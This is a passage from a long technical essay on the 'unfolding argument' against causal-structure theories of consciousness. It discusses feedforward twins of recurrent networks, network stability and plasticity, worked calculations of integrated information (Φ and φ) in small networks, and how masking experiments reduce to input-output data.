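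For any planned number of trials, then, some ε is too small to detect. As with duration, once the experiment is fixed, someone can specify a twin that passes it. The argument doesn't need to call the two systems identical, as long as it claims only that the experiment cannot distinguish them.

Small errors can grow, though. If every step doubles the difference between two states, an error of one millionth reaches about 1 after 20 steps. Tiny differences grow this way in a chaotic system, so the builder has to set the tolerance for the whole run, and a longer run needs a smaller tolerance.

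Usher (2021) argues in the seminar talk *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness* that universal approximation doesn't support a robust equivalence between the two kinds of network. On this view, the equivalence may hold for static functions from an input layer to an output layer, but not for patterns in time or for the way a network reacts to changes in its structure.

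Unrolling answers the first part of this objection, because the twin goes through the same sequence of states for T steps. It doesn't answer the second, because the twin matches the original for every sequence of inputs but can respond differently to damage. Suppose that from step 2 on, damage keeps unit h1 of the parity loop switched off. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the loop's answers are then 1, 0, 0, 0. If the same damage strikes h1 in copy 2 of the twin, the answers are 1, 0, 1, 0, because copies 3 and 4 have their own intact h1 units. To restore the match, someone would have to damage h1 in copies 2, 3 and 4.

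### Equal scores in Atari games

Doerig and colleagues offer a real-life case to show that the equivalence is more than abstract mathematics. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained a feedforward network that beat human experts at some Atari video games. In 2015 Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone got similar results with a recurrent network. Doerig and colleagues call the two systems empirically identical "to a close approximation".

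Similar scores are weak evidence for P2, which concerns the output for each input. A score adds up the results of thousands of moves, and different moves can add up to the same total. In a maze with two exits at the same distance from the start, a network that always goes left scores the same as one that always goes right, but their outputs differ every time.

The two Atari players don't receive the same inputs. The feedforward network gets the four latest screens at once, while the recurrent one gets a single screen at a time and carries earlier information forward through its loops. Hausknecht and Stone also took networks trained on complete screens and tested them on games in which the screen flickered on and off. Both kinds played worse, but the feedforward network's performance fell more. So an experiment did distinguish these two systems by their behavior alone.

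Building a true feedforward twin of the recurrent player requires unrolling it. For a five-minute game at 60 screens per second, that would take 18,000 copies of the network if it processed every screen. The twin would press the same buttons at the same moments as the original, whether or not the screen flickered, until the five minutes were up.

### Networks whose past fades

In some recurrent networks, old inputs gradually stop affecting the output. A feedforward network that receives only a fixed window of recent inputs can then match the recurrent network's output closely over a run of any length.

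Miller and Hardt give the exact condition. Take two states, x and x′, and give the network the same input u in both. The network is stable if, for some number λ below 1,

size of f(x, u) − f(x′, u) ≤ λ × size of x − x′

for all states and inputs. Each step then shrinks any difference between states by at least the factor λ. After k steps with the same inputs, what remains is at most λ^k times the difference at the start.

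A second copy of the network that starts k steps ago from a state of zero, and receives only the inputs since then, is a feedforward model with a window of k inputs. It differs from the original only because it started in the wrong state, and that error has shrunk at every step since.

For the difference to fall to 1% of its starting value, λ^k must be at most 0.01. That takes 44 steps if λ is 0.9 and 459 steps if λ is 0.99. These numbers are fractions of the starting difference, however, which may itself be large. Say that each input can move the state by at most c. The effects of earlier inputs have shrunk by λ, λ² and so on, so the state can grow to c + λc + λ²c + …, which comes to c/(1 − λ). This is 10c for λ = 0.9 and 100c for λ = 0.99. Miller and Hardt's bound includes this factor, which lengthens the window:

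| λ | Steps until the difference is 1% of its starting value | Steps until the error is at most 0.01, with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 917 |

None of these numbers depends on how long the network has been running, so one fixed twin can match a stable network indefinitely, with an error that never exceeds the chosen bound. The parity loop is not stable in this sense. If two copies of it start in states 0 and 1 and receive the same inputs, their states remain different forever, so no λ below 1 fits.

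Miller and Hardt were trying to explain why engineers in the late 2010s could replace recurrent networks with feedforward ones in translation and speech synthesis. They trained recurrent networks on four tasks, including predicting the next word of a text and the next notes of Bach chorales, and then trained them again with stability enforced. Simple recurrent networks did about as well either way. LSTMs are recurrent networks with special storage for keeping information over many steps. With stability enforced, they did as well on the music but worse on the words, where their perplexity, roughly the number of words the network's prediction is spread over, rose from 95.7 to 113.2. Stable networks cannot have long-term memory, so Miller and Hardt concluded that when a stable network matches an unstable one, either the task doesn't need such memory or the unstable network doesn't have it.

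In a masking experiment, what happens in the visual cortex on one trial probably depends mostly on the last fraction of a second. If a step lasts 10 milliseconds, 66 steps cover about two-thirds of a second, so a short window might be enough for a twin of the early visual areas. But the participant must also remember and follow instructions given at the start of the session. A twin of the whole person needs either a horizon that reaches back to those instructions or a starting state that already contains them.

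### Connections that change

So far the connection strengths have stayed fixed while the network runs. In brains they change with use, a process neuroscientists call plasticity. Some of these changes are fast enough to matter within a single trial. According to Aitken and Mihalas (2023), short-term plasticity can alter the strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, in less than a second.

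O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger argue that rapid plasticity breaks the match. Schurger also co-wrote the 2019 unfolding argument. Their paper, *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, was a preprint in 2025 and appeared in a journal in 2026. It gives several proofs that a static feedforward network, one whose connections never change, cannot be functionally equivalent to a recurrent network with rapid plasticity. Some of the proofs rely on the network's dependence on its history, others on the amount of information it accumulates or on limited resources. The paper concludes that the unfolding argument leaves researchers free to test whether plasticity and recurrence matter for consciousness, but it doesn't claim that either is necessary.

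According to Closer To Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism*, a summary that O'Reilly-Shah checked, the result holds over unbounded time because the plastic network keeps modifying itself in ways that a fixed architecture cannot track. But over unbounded time, no feedforward network can match even the parity loop, whose connections never change. Plasticity therefore matters to the unfolding argument only if it breaks the match over a fixed T.

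It doesn't, because the builder can count the connection strengths as part of the state. Write W(t) for all the strengths after step t. The network then follows two rules:

x(t) = f(x(t−1), W(t−1), u(t))

W(t) = p(W(t−1), x(t−1), x(t))

The function p is the learning rule. If z(t) stands for x(t) and W(t) together, the rules that update x and W combine into one, z(t) = F(z(t−1), u(t)), and F never changes. This rule has the same form as the rule for an ordinary recurrent network, so the same proof by induction applies. In the twin, the original's connection strengths are values that each copy passes to the next, and the twin's own connections stay fixed.

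A synapse that tires with use makes a small example. Its strength starts at 2. The receiving unit fires if an input arrives while the strength is at least 1, and every firing lowers the strength by 1. Here is the result for the input 1, 0, 1, 1:

| Step | Input | Strength before | Output | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

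The same input gives an output of 1 at the first step and 0 at the fourth, so no fixed rule that uses only the current input can reproduce the outputs. A static twin with four copies and constant weights reproduces all four outputs in the table. In each copy, a threshold unit receives the old strength with weight 1 and the input with weight 2, and switches on if the sum reaches 3. A second unit subtracts the first unit's output from the old strength and passes the result to the next copy.

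Neuroscientists already model brains in a similar way. *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics* (Clark and Abbott, 2024) treats neurons and the connections between them as variables that affect one another.

Plastic strengths depend on the inputs, so the twin has to compute them as it goes. Giving each copy different fixed weights would only work for strengths that change on a schedule known in advance.

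This makes the twin much larger. A network of 1,000 units, each connected to every unit including itself, has a million connection strengths, and every copy has to carry all of them. The twin must also multiply these strengths by signals. Units that only add weighted signals may do this inexactly when the values are continuous. If so, the match is approximate again.

Hoel makes a related criticism of the plasticity proofs. Many of them assume limited resources, so they do not rule out an infinite static system that contains every possible history. A twin for a fixed T can be finite, so the gap in the proofs is wider than Hoel's example suggests.

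Hoel nevertheless thinks that static systems cannot substitute for learning ones, and uses this to argue that today's language models are not conscious. Hoel calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, apart from randomness. A static system might overcome this limit by taking the whole history as an additional input, but Hoel thinks it then computes a different function and is no longer a proper substitute.

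The unrolled tired synapse receives one input at a time, as the original does, and gives different outputs to the same input although none of its connections change, so it fits neither description. Hoel's objection would be stronger if the whole string arrived at once, because the original never receives its past inputs again.

O'Reilly-Shah also objects that a brain's inputs depend on what the person has just done, so nobody can list them in advance. This is a problem for a network that needs all its inputs at the start, but not for an unrolled twin that gives an output at every step, because the proof that the twin matches the original covers any sequence of inputs. If the surroundings respond in the same way to the same outputs, the twin and the original give the same output at step 1, so they receive the same input at step 2, and so on up to step T.

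Plasticity does rule out the easier way around the horizon that works for networks where the effects of past inputs fade. Like the parity loop, a synapse that keeps a change permanently can leave two networks with different histories different forever. A short window of recent inputs is then not enough, and T has to cover everything since the starting state.

### Simulating the brain instead

*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022), a reply to critics, includes a version of the argument that needs no feedforward twin. As Usher and colleagues describe it, the twin is replaced by a computer that simulates someone's brain and controls a robot. The computer runs the simulation one operation at a time, so its parts interact quite differently from neurons. But the robot would pass every consciousness test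 that the person passes, so no such test would give a reason to call only one of them conscious. Doerig and colleagues had already raised the idea in 2019, when they pointed out that neural networks are not the only universal systems and that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could be used instead.

This version does avoid the horizon. A program for running parity stores one bit and flips it whenever a 1 arrives, so it can run for as long as the computer has power without using more memory. A program can also handle plasticity by overwriting the old connection strengths with the new ones. O'Reilly-Shah accepts the claim about simulation as a statement about input-output functions, but adds that a system able to keep up with a plastic brain indefinitely must reproduce the brain's plasticity, its order in time and its exchange with the environment. On O'Reilly-Shah's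 theory, such a system would be conscious too.

A simulation rounds its numbers and divides time into steps, and in a chaotic brain the resulting small errors would grow until the robot's choices differed from the person's. The robot might still behave as the person could have, giving the same proportion of "seen" answers at each delay between target and mask, which is what a masking experiment measures. The computer would also have to run fast enough for the robot's reaction times to match the person's.

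A computer isn't limited by the horizon because it isn't feedforward. It stores results and reuses them, which requires loops in its circuits. The new version of the argument therefore gives up the simple contrast between a system with loops and a system with none. This hardly matters for IIT, because Tononi and Koch already deny that such a computer would have anything like the brain's experience. It is harder to tell what RPT implies, because it is unclear whether a program that calculates the effects of feedback contains feedback itself.

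Usher and colleagues reject both versions of the argument, though they call the simulation premise "somewhat less controversial" than P2. They compare this premise with the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment in which the people of China simulate a brain, each acting as one neuron and signaling by telephone. The system would behave as the brain does, perhaps more slowly, but most people hesitate to say that it tastes chocolate ice cream. Block used the case to argue against functionalism, while Herzog and colleagues use a similar pair of systems to argue against functionalism's rivals.

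## Comparing integration in networks that behave alike

A feedforward twin is a problem for a causal structure theory only if the theory treats the twin and the original differently. For RPT, the difference is clear from the wiring. For IIT, Φ has to be calculated, and it is zero for every feedforward twin. Conversely, one can add a part with high Φ to a feedforward network without changing what the network does.

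### Why a network without loops has a Φ of zero

IIT cuts a network in one direction, replacing the signals from one group of units to the rest with noise and leaving the signals coming back unchanged. If any one of these cuts loses no information, Φ is zero.

Every feedforward network has a cut with zero loss, the minimum possible. In the twin of the parity loop, the first layer receives the input u(1) and a constant, but nothing from any other unit in the twin. Cutting from the rest of the twin to the first layer therefore removes no signal, and every unit behaves exactly as before. The same holds for any feedforward network, regardless of its size, the functions its units compute or any noise in them.

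This covers the network as a whole, but a part of a network can be integrated when the whole is not. Among overlapping groups of units, IIT counts only the group with the highest integrated information as conscious, and calls it a complex. Recent versions of the theory identify complexes using a quantity written as a small φ, which measures how much a cut lowers the probability of the next state that the present state most favors, and does the same for the past state. The 2014 version's Φ compared entire cause-effect structures, so its scale is different, but both quantities are zero when a cut changes nothing.

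*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) compares two networks of three units, in which each unit copies one unit correctly 75% of the time. In one network, the units copy each other in a loop, and φ is 0.49. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. The φ of that whole network is 0, but the φ of the pair is 0.66. When all three units are on, each possible next state has the same probability in both networks.

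A feedforward network can't hide an integrated pair in this way. If every unit in some group received a signal from a unit in the same group, tracing the signals backward would eventually lead to a unit already visited, because the group is finite, and the group would contain a loop. So every group in a feedforward network has at least one unit that receives nothing from the group, and cutting the connections from the group into that unit loses nothing. Oizumi and colleagues get the same result by removing layers. The input layer has no causes inside the system and the output layer has no effects inside it, so neither can belong to a complex. Removing them leaves a smaller feedforward network whose input and output layers can be ruled out in the same way.

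The result depends on the cuts being one-way. Cutting the connections in both directions would damage the twin, because its later layers depend on its first. Oizumi and colleagues choose one-way cuts because they take the unity of experience to require that every part of a conscious system both affects the rest and is affected by it. The twin's zero integration therefore follows from how IIT defines integration, so no measurement is needed to establish it and none could refute it.

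### Pairs with computed values

The recurrent network that Oizumi and colleagues drew has a Φ above zero in every state. In the state where Φ is 0.76, it has 17 concepts. A concept is a unit or group of units that constrains the network's past and future in a way that its parts taken separately do not. Each unit or group can supply at most one concept, and four units give only 15 such combinations, so the complex must have at least five units. In the much larger network that uses delay chains to behave the same way, no group of units forms a complex.

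The extra units are not what removes the integration. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* describes two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Both circuits store three bits, and both step through eight states and return to 000, which lifts the barrier. They differ only in which three-bit label stands for each count:

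| Quarters received | Looped circuit | Counter circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

In the counter circuit, the first bit flips with every quarter, the second flips if the first is 1, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. Influence runs only from left to right, so cutting the connections from the third bit back to the others loses nothing, and Φ is 0 in all eight states. The looped circuit uses randomly chosen labels. With those labels, the first bit depends on the third and the third on the first, and Φ is above 0 in all eight states.

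The counter circuit is not strictly feedforward, because each bit depends on its own previous value. This dependence also means the circuit has no horizon and can count quarters indefinitely. As in Tanabe's example, the zero applies to the circuit as a whole, and the only loops are within single bits.

*Same Behavior, Different Mechanism* (Wu and He, 2026) describes a pair of four-unit networks whose numbers can be checked with a calculator. In the parity network, each unit switches on if an odd number of the other three are on. The units make independent errors and follow this rule correctly with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. In the other network, a chain, unit 1 is a fair coin flip, and units 2, 3 and 4 each copy the unit before them correctly with a probability of about 0.697.

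The experimenter sets all four units, and the value given to unit 1 is the input. Two steps later, the experimenter reads the output from unit 1 of the parity network or unit 3 of the chain.

Without errors, the parity network would give the input back exactly. At the first step, units 2, 3 and 4 each compute a parity, and at the second step unit 1 computes the parity of their three results. The starting value of unit 1 has entered all three results, and the starting value of each other unit has entered two. A value that enters twice has no effect on a parity, so only the starting value of unit 1 is left. With errors, the output equals the input whenever an even number of the four computations go wrong. The probability of this is

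½ × (1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) = 0.578

where each factor is twice a unit's reliability minus 1. In the chain, the output equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, and 0.697² + 0.303² is also 0.578. In both networks the starting values of the other units drop out, so the match holds from all 16 starting states.

The chain has a φ of 0, because nothing feeds unit 1. In the parity network, the next state that the present state most favors is the one in which all four units compute correctly. Its probability is 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.85, or 0.44. The cut that determines φ severs the inputs of the least reliable unit, which then does no better than a coin flip, so 0.5 replaces 0.78 in the product. The loss is the original probability times the logarithm of the ratio:

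φ = 0.44 × log₂(0.78 / 0.5) = 0.28 bits

The value is the same in every state of the network.

The example depends on its units being unreliable. A 2026 refinement of IIT, which Tanabe sets out, caps φ at −log₂ of the probability of the favored next state. If every unit were perfectly reliable, that probability would be 1 and φ would be 0, however many loops the network had. Even the looped light detector, which had a Φ of 1 under the 2014 version of the theory, gets a φ of 0. The refinement doesn't help against the unfolding argument, though, because neurons are noisy and noisy networks can be unrolled too.

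The parity network and the chain match only at a delay of two steps. After one step, unit 1 of the parity network doesn't depend on its own starting value, but unit 2 of the chain is a copy of unit 1's starting value. From the starting state that best distinguishes the networks, an observer who read the output after one step could guess the network correctly from a single trial about 74% of the time. After three steps, the networks still differ, but by less.

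Wu and He close this gap with a general proposition. For any network of n units that update in steps, each with its own independent noise, and any horizon T, there is a feedforward network of n(T + 1) units with a φ of 0. Its last layer at step T has exactly the same probabilities as the original network at step T, whatever the starting state. The construction is ordinary unrolling, with one more layer at the bottom to hold the starting state. φ is 0 because the bottom layer receives no input, so cutting the connections into it loses nothing. For the parity network and a horizon of two steps, the feedforward network has 12 units in three layers. Its middle layer at step 1 also matches the parity network at step 1, so an observer who reads each layer at the right time finds no discrepancy at either step.

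Therefore, no test of inputs and outputs at that delay can show that φ is above zero when the network's size is unknown. A tester who knew that the box held only four units could rule out a 12-unit twin.

### Looking inside the pair

Input-output trials at the two-step delay give no evidence about whether the box holds the parity network or the chain, no matter how many are run, but recording an interior unit does. One step after the experimenter sets the units, unit 2 of the chain depends only on unit 1, while unit 2 of the parity network also depends on units 3 and 4. Wu and He calculated how many trials are needed, if the box holds the parity network, for the expected evidence to favor it by 20 to 1. They assumed that the experimenter knows both candidates exactly and that the sensor inverts its readings on 10% of trials.

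| What the experimenter records | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Input and output only | No number is enough |
| Unit 2, one step later | About 17 |
| Three units, one step later | About 6 |
| All four units, one step later | About 4 |
| Three units, two steps later | About 53 |

The last recording is slower because a second round of errors blurs the difference.

Distinguishing two known candidates is much easier than measuring φ in an unknown network. If the reliability of unit 4 in the parity network drops from 0.85 to 0.55, φ falls from 0.28 to 0.04. But unit 4's errors don't reach the other three units until the following step, so someone who records only those three, one step after setting the network's state, sees the same data in both cases. More trials wouldn't reveal the difference, but recording unit 4 or waiting another step would. Most neurons in a brain go unrecorded, so this is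 a serious obstacle to measuring φ there.

These recordings show which network is in the box. Whether they may also count as evidence of consciousness is what premise P4 disputes.

### Raising Φ without changing behavior

The appendices to the 2019 paper by Doerig and colleagues reverse the construction, starting from systems whose Φ grows without limit as they get larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described several such systems in 2014, including grids of XOR gates, and Tononi agreed that Φ is high in such cases.

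Suppose that a feedforward network computes a function F in two stages, first f_α and then f_β. The builder inserts a high-Φ device between the stages. The device turns whatever it receives into something else, and g is the function that describes this change. After the device comes a feedforward network that computes the inverse function, g⁻¹, and so undoes the change. The whole then computes

f_β(g⁻¹(g(f_α(x)))) = f_β(f_α(x)) = F(x)

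The outputs are the same as before, but the network now contains a part with a high Φ.

In an error-free version of the four-unit parity network, the device applies a function g that replaces each value from the first stage with the parity of the other three. If the first stage produces 1, 0, 1, 1, g gives 0, 1, 0, 0, and applying g again gives 1, 0, 1, 1. Because g is its own inverse, a feedforward layer that computes the same parities restores the original values.

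Such a layer exists only if g never turns two different inputs into the same output. A parity network of three units fails this condition because it turns both 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 0, and no later layer can recover which one came in. Doerig and colleagues therefore claim only that some high-Φ devices are suitable. Their example, taken from Aaronson, is a system that repeatedly multiplies its input by a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible.

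Under the 2026 refinement, an error-free device has a φ of 0. A device with a φ above 0 must therefore make random errors, so g⁻¹ cannot invert it exactly. If each unit of the four-unit parity network is 99% reliable, about 4% of passes contain an error and φ is still only 0.06.

A larger device can have both a higher φ and a reliable inverse. Tanabe derives a formula for a ring of n units, each of which copies its neighbor with reliability η:

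φ = min{2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η}

For 300 units with a reliability of 99.77%, this gives a φ of about 1 bit, although on average fewer than one unit goes wrong at each step. A feedforward layer undoes the ring's effect by shifting every value back by one place. If the builder also carries each of 100 values on three units and takes a majority vote afterward, all 100 values come through correctly in about 99.8% of passes. The behavior no longer matches exactly, but using more units per value makes the difference as small as the builder likes.

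A device with loops may also hold traces of an earlier input when the next one arrives. Its output then depends on both inputs, so no function of the latest output alone will recover the latest input. The builder can reset the device before each use, or a relay can pass the device's previous state to the inverse network, which removes the loops' contribution.

The inserted device must also have the highest Φ in the system, since IIT excludes any group of units that overlaps with a more integrated one. A feedforward host always meets this condition. No unit of the host is on a loop, so nothing it influences ever sends a signal back to it. Any group that includes a host unit can therefore be cut in one direction without losing anything, which gives it a Φ of zero, so only groups inside the device can have a Φ above zero. Doerig and colleagues say that the network then has exactly the Φ of the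 device. In IIT's terms, though, the network as a whole still has a Φ of zero, and the device is the complex inside it.

The same trick would be less predictable in a brain, because a device inserted into the middle of the cortex would be part of the cortex's own loops, and the most integrated group might then include both device and cortex. To avoid this, the builder would have to unfold the brain first.

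Connecting the device at the side and ignoring its output would be simpler, because g wouldn't need an inverse. But a defender of IIT could then say that the box contains two systems, a conscious device and an unconscious network that produces the reports. Putting the device in line weakens this reply, because every report then depends on signals that have passed through the complex. The units that produce the report are still outside the complex, but according to IIT, the same is true in humans. Oizumi and colleagues hold that activity in the brain's motor pathways, which produce speech and button presses, does not contribute directly to consciousness.

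Doerig and colleagues also describe a design in which the high-Φ part helps compute the output. In an echo state network, inputs drive a fixed population of recurrent units, called the reservoir, and a feedforward readout learns to extract the correct output from the reservoir's activity. A large enough reservoir with varied enough dynamics can support any function, so a high-Φ device with such dynamics can serve as the reservoir. The condition on g is weaker here because the readout doesn't have to reconstruct the input. The reservoir only has to respond differently to inputs that require different outputs.

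### Smelling ham and reporting a cat

IIT is meant to explain both what an experience is like and how much of it there is. In the theory, the cause-effect structure of a complex determines the quality of its experience. Doerig and colleagues use this claim to separate what a system reports from what it experiences according to IIT.

In one thought experiment, a feedforward network takes part in a binocular rivalry task, with a cat's face shown to one eye and a red house to the other. The network reports seeing each in turn, as a person would, but according to IIT it experiences nothing. A builder then inserts a recurrent module whose wiring and state have the structure that IIT assigns to the smell of ham, followed by a feedforward network that undoes the module's effect on the signal. The module is the only complex in the system, so according to IIT the system smells ham while it reports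 seeing a cat. The builder could instead insert a module for seeing a cat, but the report would then be true only by coincidence.

Nobody knows what the ham module would look like, and its structure would be too complicated for anyone to calculate. But Oizumi and colleagues accept the principle behind it in a simpler case. They hold that a complex's experience concerns only the complex itself, so a light detector and a temperature detector with the same internal wiring have the same experience.

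The example has a gap. According to IIT, the quality of an experience depends on the state of the complex as well as its wiring, and the signal passing through the module changes the module's state. The module might therefore smell ham when the signal stands for the cat and have some other experience when it stands for the house. The system's reports would still be wrong, but they would change whenever its experience changed.

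At least one complex, the looped light detector, avoids this. According to Oizumi and colleagues, it has the same minimal experience in all four of its states when exactly one of its two lights is on. D and P then swap values at each step, so a second swap restores them. The detector therefore meets Doerig and colleagues' condition as it stands. A signal that stands for "cat" or "house" can pass through it intact, and on the 2014 version of IIT the system's experience would stay the same throughout. Nobody has shown that a complex with an experience as rich as the smell of ham can do the same.

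### Double dissociation

In neuropsychology, a double dissociation occurs when one patient has lost an ability and kept another, while a second patient shows the reverse. This is good evidence that the two abilities don't depend on each other. Doerig and colleagues apply the term to the relation between causal structure and the results of experiments on consciousness.

In Doerig and colleagues' example, a feedforward network with a Φ of zero behaves like an awake person. It answers questions, describes what it sees and reports the arrow in the masking experiment when the pause is long. Another network behaves like a person in dreamless sleep but contains an inserted device with a higher Φ than any waking brain. So a high Φ is neither necessary nor sufficient for the behavior that researchers use to tell waking from sleep. Doerig and colleagues make the same argument about RPT, because a network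 can report the figure in the figure-ground experiment without loops, or fail to report it despite having many. The ham example extends the point from the amount of consciousness to its content.

In neuropsychology, the evidence for a double dissociation comes from real patients, whereas these networks exist only as constructions. In humans, proxies for Φ do rise and fall with consciousness, which Doerig and colleagues attribute to integration being useful. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, cites computer simulations in which small artificial agents evolve under biological constraints and, in sufficiently complex environments, their integrated information increases over the generations. Integration and capable behavior would then occur together in evolved creatures, even if a builder could separate them.

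Advocates of IIT don't dispute the constructions. Doerig and colleagues' argument requires only that networks with the same inputs and outputs can differ in integrated information. Albantakis, who has helped to develop the theory, argues that two such systems can even pass through the same sequence of states as wholes and still differ in both integrated information and experience, because IIT also counts how every subset of units constrains the others. On this view, the networks show integrated information varying independently of the evidence about consciousness only if that evidence consists of behavior.

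## Describing a consciousness experiment as inputs and outputs

Two networks that behave alike can differ in integration, but this counts against IIT only if the evidence about consciousness consists of behavior. Doerig and colleagues begin arguing that it does with two premises, P1 and P3. P1 is that researchers rely on physical measurements, which in consciousness research rest on what subjects report about their experience. P3 is that no experiment relying on physical measurement can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.

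### From reports to experiences

Researchers cannot measure an experience of red directly, so they record an answer or a button press and infer the experience from it. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, write this inference as a function inf, where o is the data from one trial and inf(o) is the inferred experience. In a masking trial, inf maps the answer "I saw the arrow clearly" to an experience of an arrow. A theory also makes a prediction from o, usually from a different part of the data, such as recordings of brain activity, and a test compares this prediction with inf(o).

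Experimenters sometimes don't ask the subject anything. If they show a red square to a healthy person, for example, they will assume that the person sees red. Kleiner and Hoel treat this as a report that the experimenter takes for granted.

Usher and colleagues use a similar case against P1. If an awake, attentive person looks at a clear, unmasked image, we can infer without measuring anything that the person sees it, because we know we would see it ourselves. They conclude that first-person experience is evidence in its own right. Herzog and colleagues had already rejected this idea in 2022, telling earlier critics that experience can be measured only through reports, brain activity and the relation between the two.

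The example doesn't distinguish a brain from its twin, though, because the twin can face the same clear image and behave just as attentively. Only the assumption that the subject's brain resembles ours could block the inference, and Usher and colleagues do require that resemblance before trusting anyone's reports. They also require that the person isn't lying and that the route from experience to speech or movement is intact. A twin can meet both of those conditions, so the disagreement is about whether its wiring makes it too different from us.

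Doerig and colleagues describe vision as a function from pictures on the retina to "the elicited percepts" or reports about them. Only the reports can count as outputs. Unrolling guarantees that the twin's output units take the same values as the original's, so if percepts counted as outputs, P2 would guarantee that the twin has the same percepts, which is the point in dispute.

### One masking experiment in full

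Peremen and Lamy (2014), in *Comparing unconscious processing during continuous flash suppression and meta-contrast masking*, ran a version of the arrow experiment with students at Tel Aviv University. Each trial began with a plus sign for half a second. A small arrow, the prime, then appeared for 24 milliseconds, and a larger arrow served as the mask. Participants first pressed a key for the direction of the larger arrow, as fast as they could, and then rated how well they had seen the small one. Five percent of trials had no prime. On another 10%, the larger arrow had a blunt head, and participants pressed the space bar instead of giving the usual answers.

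| | Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Instructions and practice | The rules, a slowed-down demonstration, 100 practice trials |
| Input | Prime | Left, right or none |
| Input | Interval from the start of the prime to the start of the mask | 0, 24, 47, 71, 94 or 118 ms |
| Input | Mask | Left, right or blunt |
| Output | First key | 1 for left, 3 for right, or the space bar |
| Output | Reaction time | Time from the mask to the first key |
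| Output | Visibility rating | 0 ("I saw nothing at all") to 3 ("I saw the arrow clearly") |

The instructions to subjects count as inputs because they change the subjects' answers. According to the review *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, the interval at which masking is strongest varies with the criterion the experimenter asks subjects to use.

The function that joins the inputs to the outputs can't take one trial at a time, because a person's answer on trial 300 may depend on fatigue or on the rating given on trial 299. It has to take everything since the starting state:

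y(t) = F(u(1), u(2), …, u(t))

Here u(t) is what reaches the subject's eyes and ears at step t, and y(t) is what the subject's hands do. Reaction time is not a separate output, since it is the number of steps between the mask's appearance in u and the key press in y. If each trial takes three seconds, the 500 trials and the practice together last half an hour, so a twin with one-millisecond steps needs 1.8 million copies of the brain.

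Suppose that a subject's first four trials go like this:

| Trial | Prime | Interval | Mask | First key | Reaction time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 118 ms | Left | 1 | 640 ms | 3 |
| 2 | Right | 47 ms | Left | 1 | 671 ms | 0 |
| 3 | None | – | Right | 3 | 618 ms | 0 |
| 4 | Left | 94 ms | Blunt | Space bar | 702 ms | – |

The twin starts in the state that the subject's brain was in before the instructions, and it receives the same words and images. By the proof for unrolling, its output matches the subject's at every step. In trial 1, both wait 640 milliseconds after the mask appears, press 1, and then press 3 for the rating. The computer starts a new trial as soon as it receives the rating, so trial 2 begins at the same step for both, and they are still in matching states. By the same reasoning, each later row, up to row 500, also matches.

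But brains are noisy, so the same subject wouldn't produce the same rows twice. If the twin has the same kind of noise, each possible table is as likely to come from the twin as from the subject. Their rows match exactly if the noise also takes the same values in both.

Any statistic that a researcher computes from the rows then agrees too. Peremen and Lamy analyzed the data of 20 participants and found these average reaction times, in milliseconds:

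| Rating | Arrows agree | Arrows disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 606.2 | 655.6 | 49.4 |
| 1 | 640.9 | 683.8 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 693.7 | 746.2 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 653.5 | 747.3 | 93.8 |

Participants were slower when the arrows pointed in different directions, even on trials where they said they had seen no prime. Researchers call this effect priming. Feedforward twins of the 20 participants would show the same 49-millisecond priming from arrows that they rated 0. According to IIT, a feedforward twin sees nothing, so its ratings of 0 would be true and its ratings from 1 to 3 would be false.

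The timing column is the easiest for someone building the twin to get wrong. *Time consciousness* says a network and its twin differ in how they produce an output, not when, but this holds only if the twin's extra layers don't slow it down. If they delay every key press by 30 milliseconds, an experimenter who knows the subject's usual speed can spot the twin. The priming effect would stay the same, because it is the difference between two average response times and the delay adds equally to both.

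### Which column counts as evidence

Reaction time and the visibility rating are both physical measurements, but they measure different things. Vorberg, Mattler and colleagues (2003) found in *Different time courses for visual perception and action priming* that priming followed the same time course whether or not people could report the prime. To learn what the subject saw, a researcher therefore needs the rating or something like it.

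Many researchers prefer an objective test, in which the subject guesses the prime's direction and counts as unaware only if the guesses are no better than chance. A subject who rates a prime 0 but guesses well would count as aware on this test and unaware on the scale. In Kleiner and Hoel's terms, the test and the scale use different versions of inf. Neither version distinguishes a brain from its twin, because both use only the subject's answers.

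The masking function also depends on the details of the experiment. Doerig and colleagues describe a target that becomes easier to see as the interval before the mask gets longer. Trußner, Albrecht and Mattler (2024), in *Metacontrast masking does not change with different display technologies*, call this type A masking. In type B masking, visibility is lowest at intermediate intervals and higher at shorter and longer ones. Peremen and Lamy found a type B trend, with the lowest ratings at 47 milliseconds, but it was not statistically significant.

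The type depends on the observer as well as the display, and a change of 10 to 20 milliseconds in the interval can have a large effect on visibility. Trußner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which lengthening the mask by 8 milliseconds turned type B almost completely into type A. The masking experiment therefore has no single function, and each twin has to copy one observer. The twin's inputs have to be the light that reaches the eye, because on an old tube monitor a programmed gap of zero between target and mask contains about 9 milliseconds of darkness.

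### Magnetic pulses and electrodes

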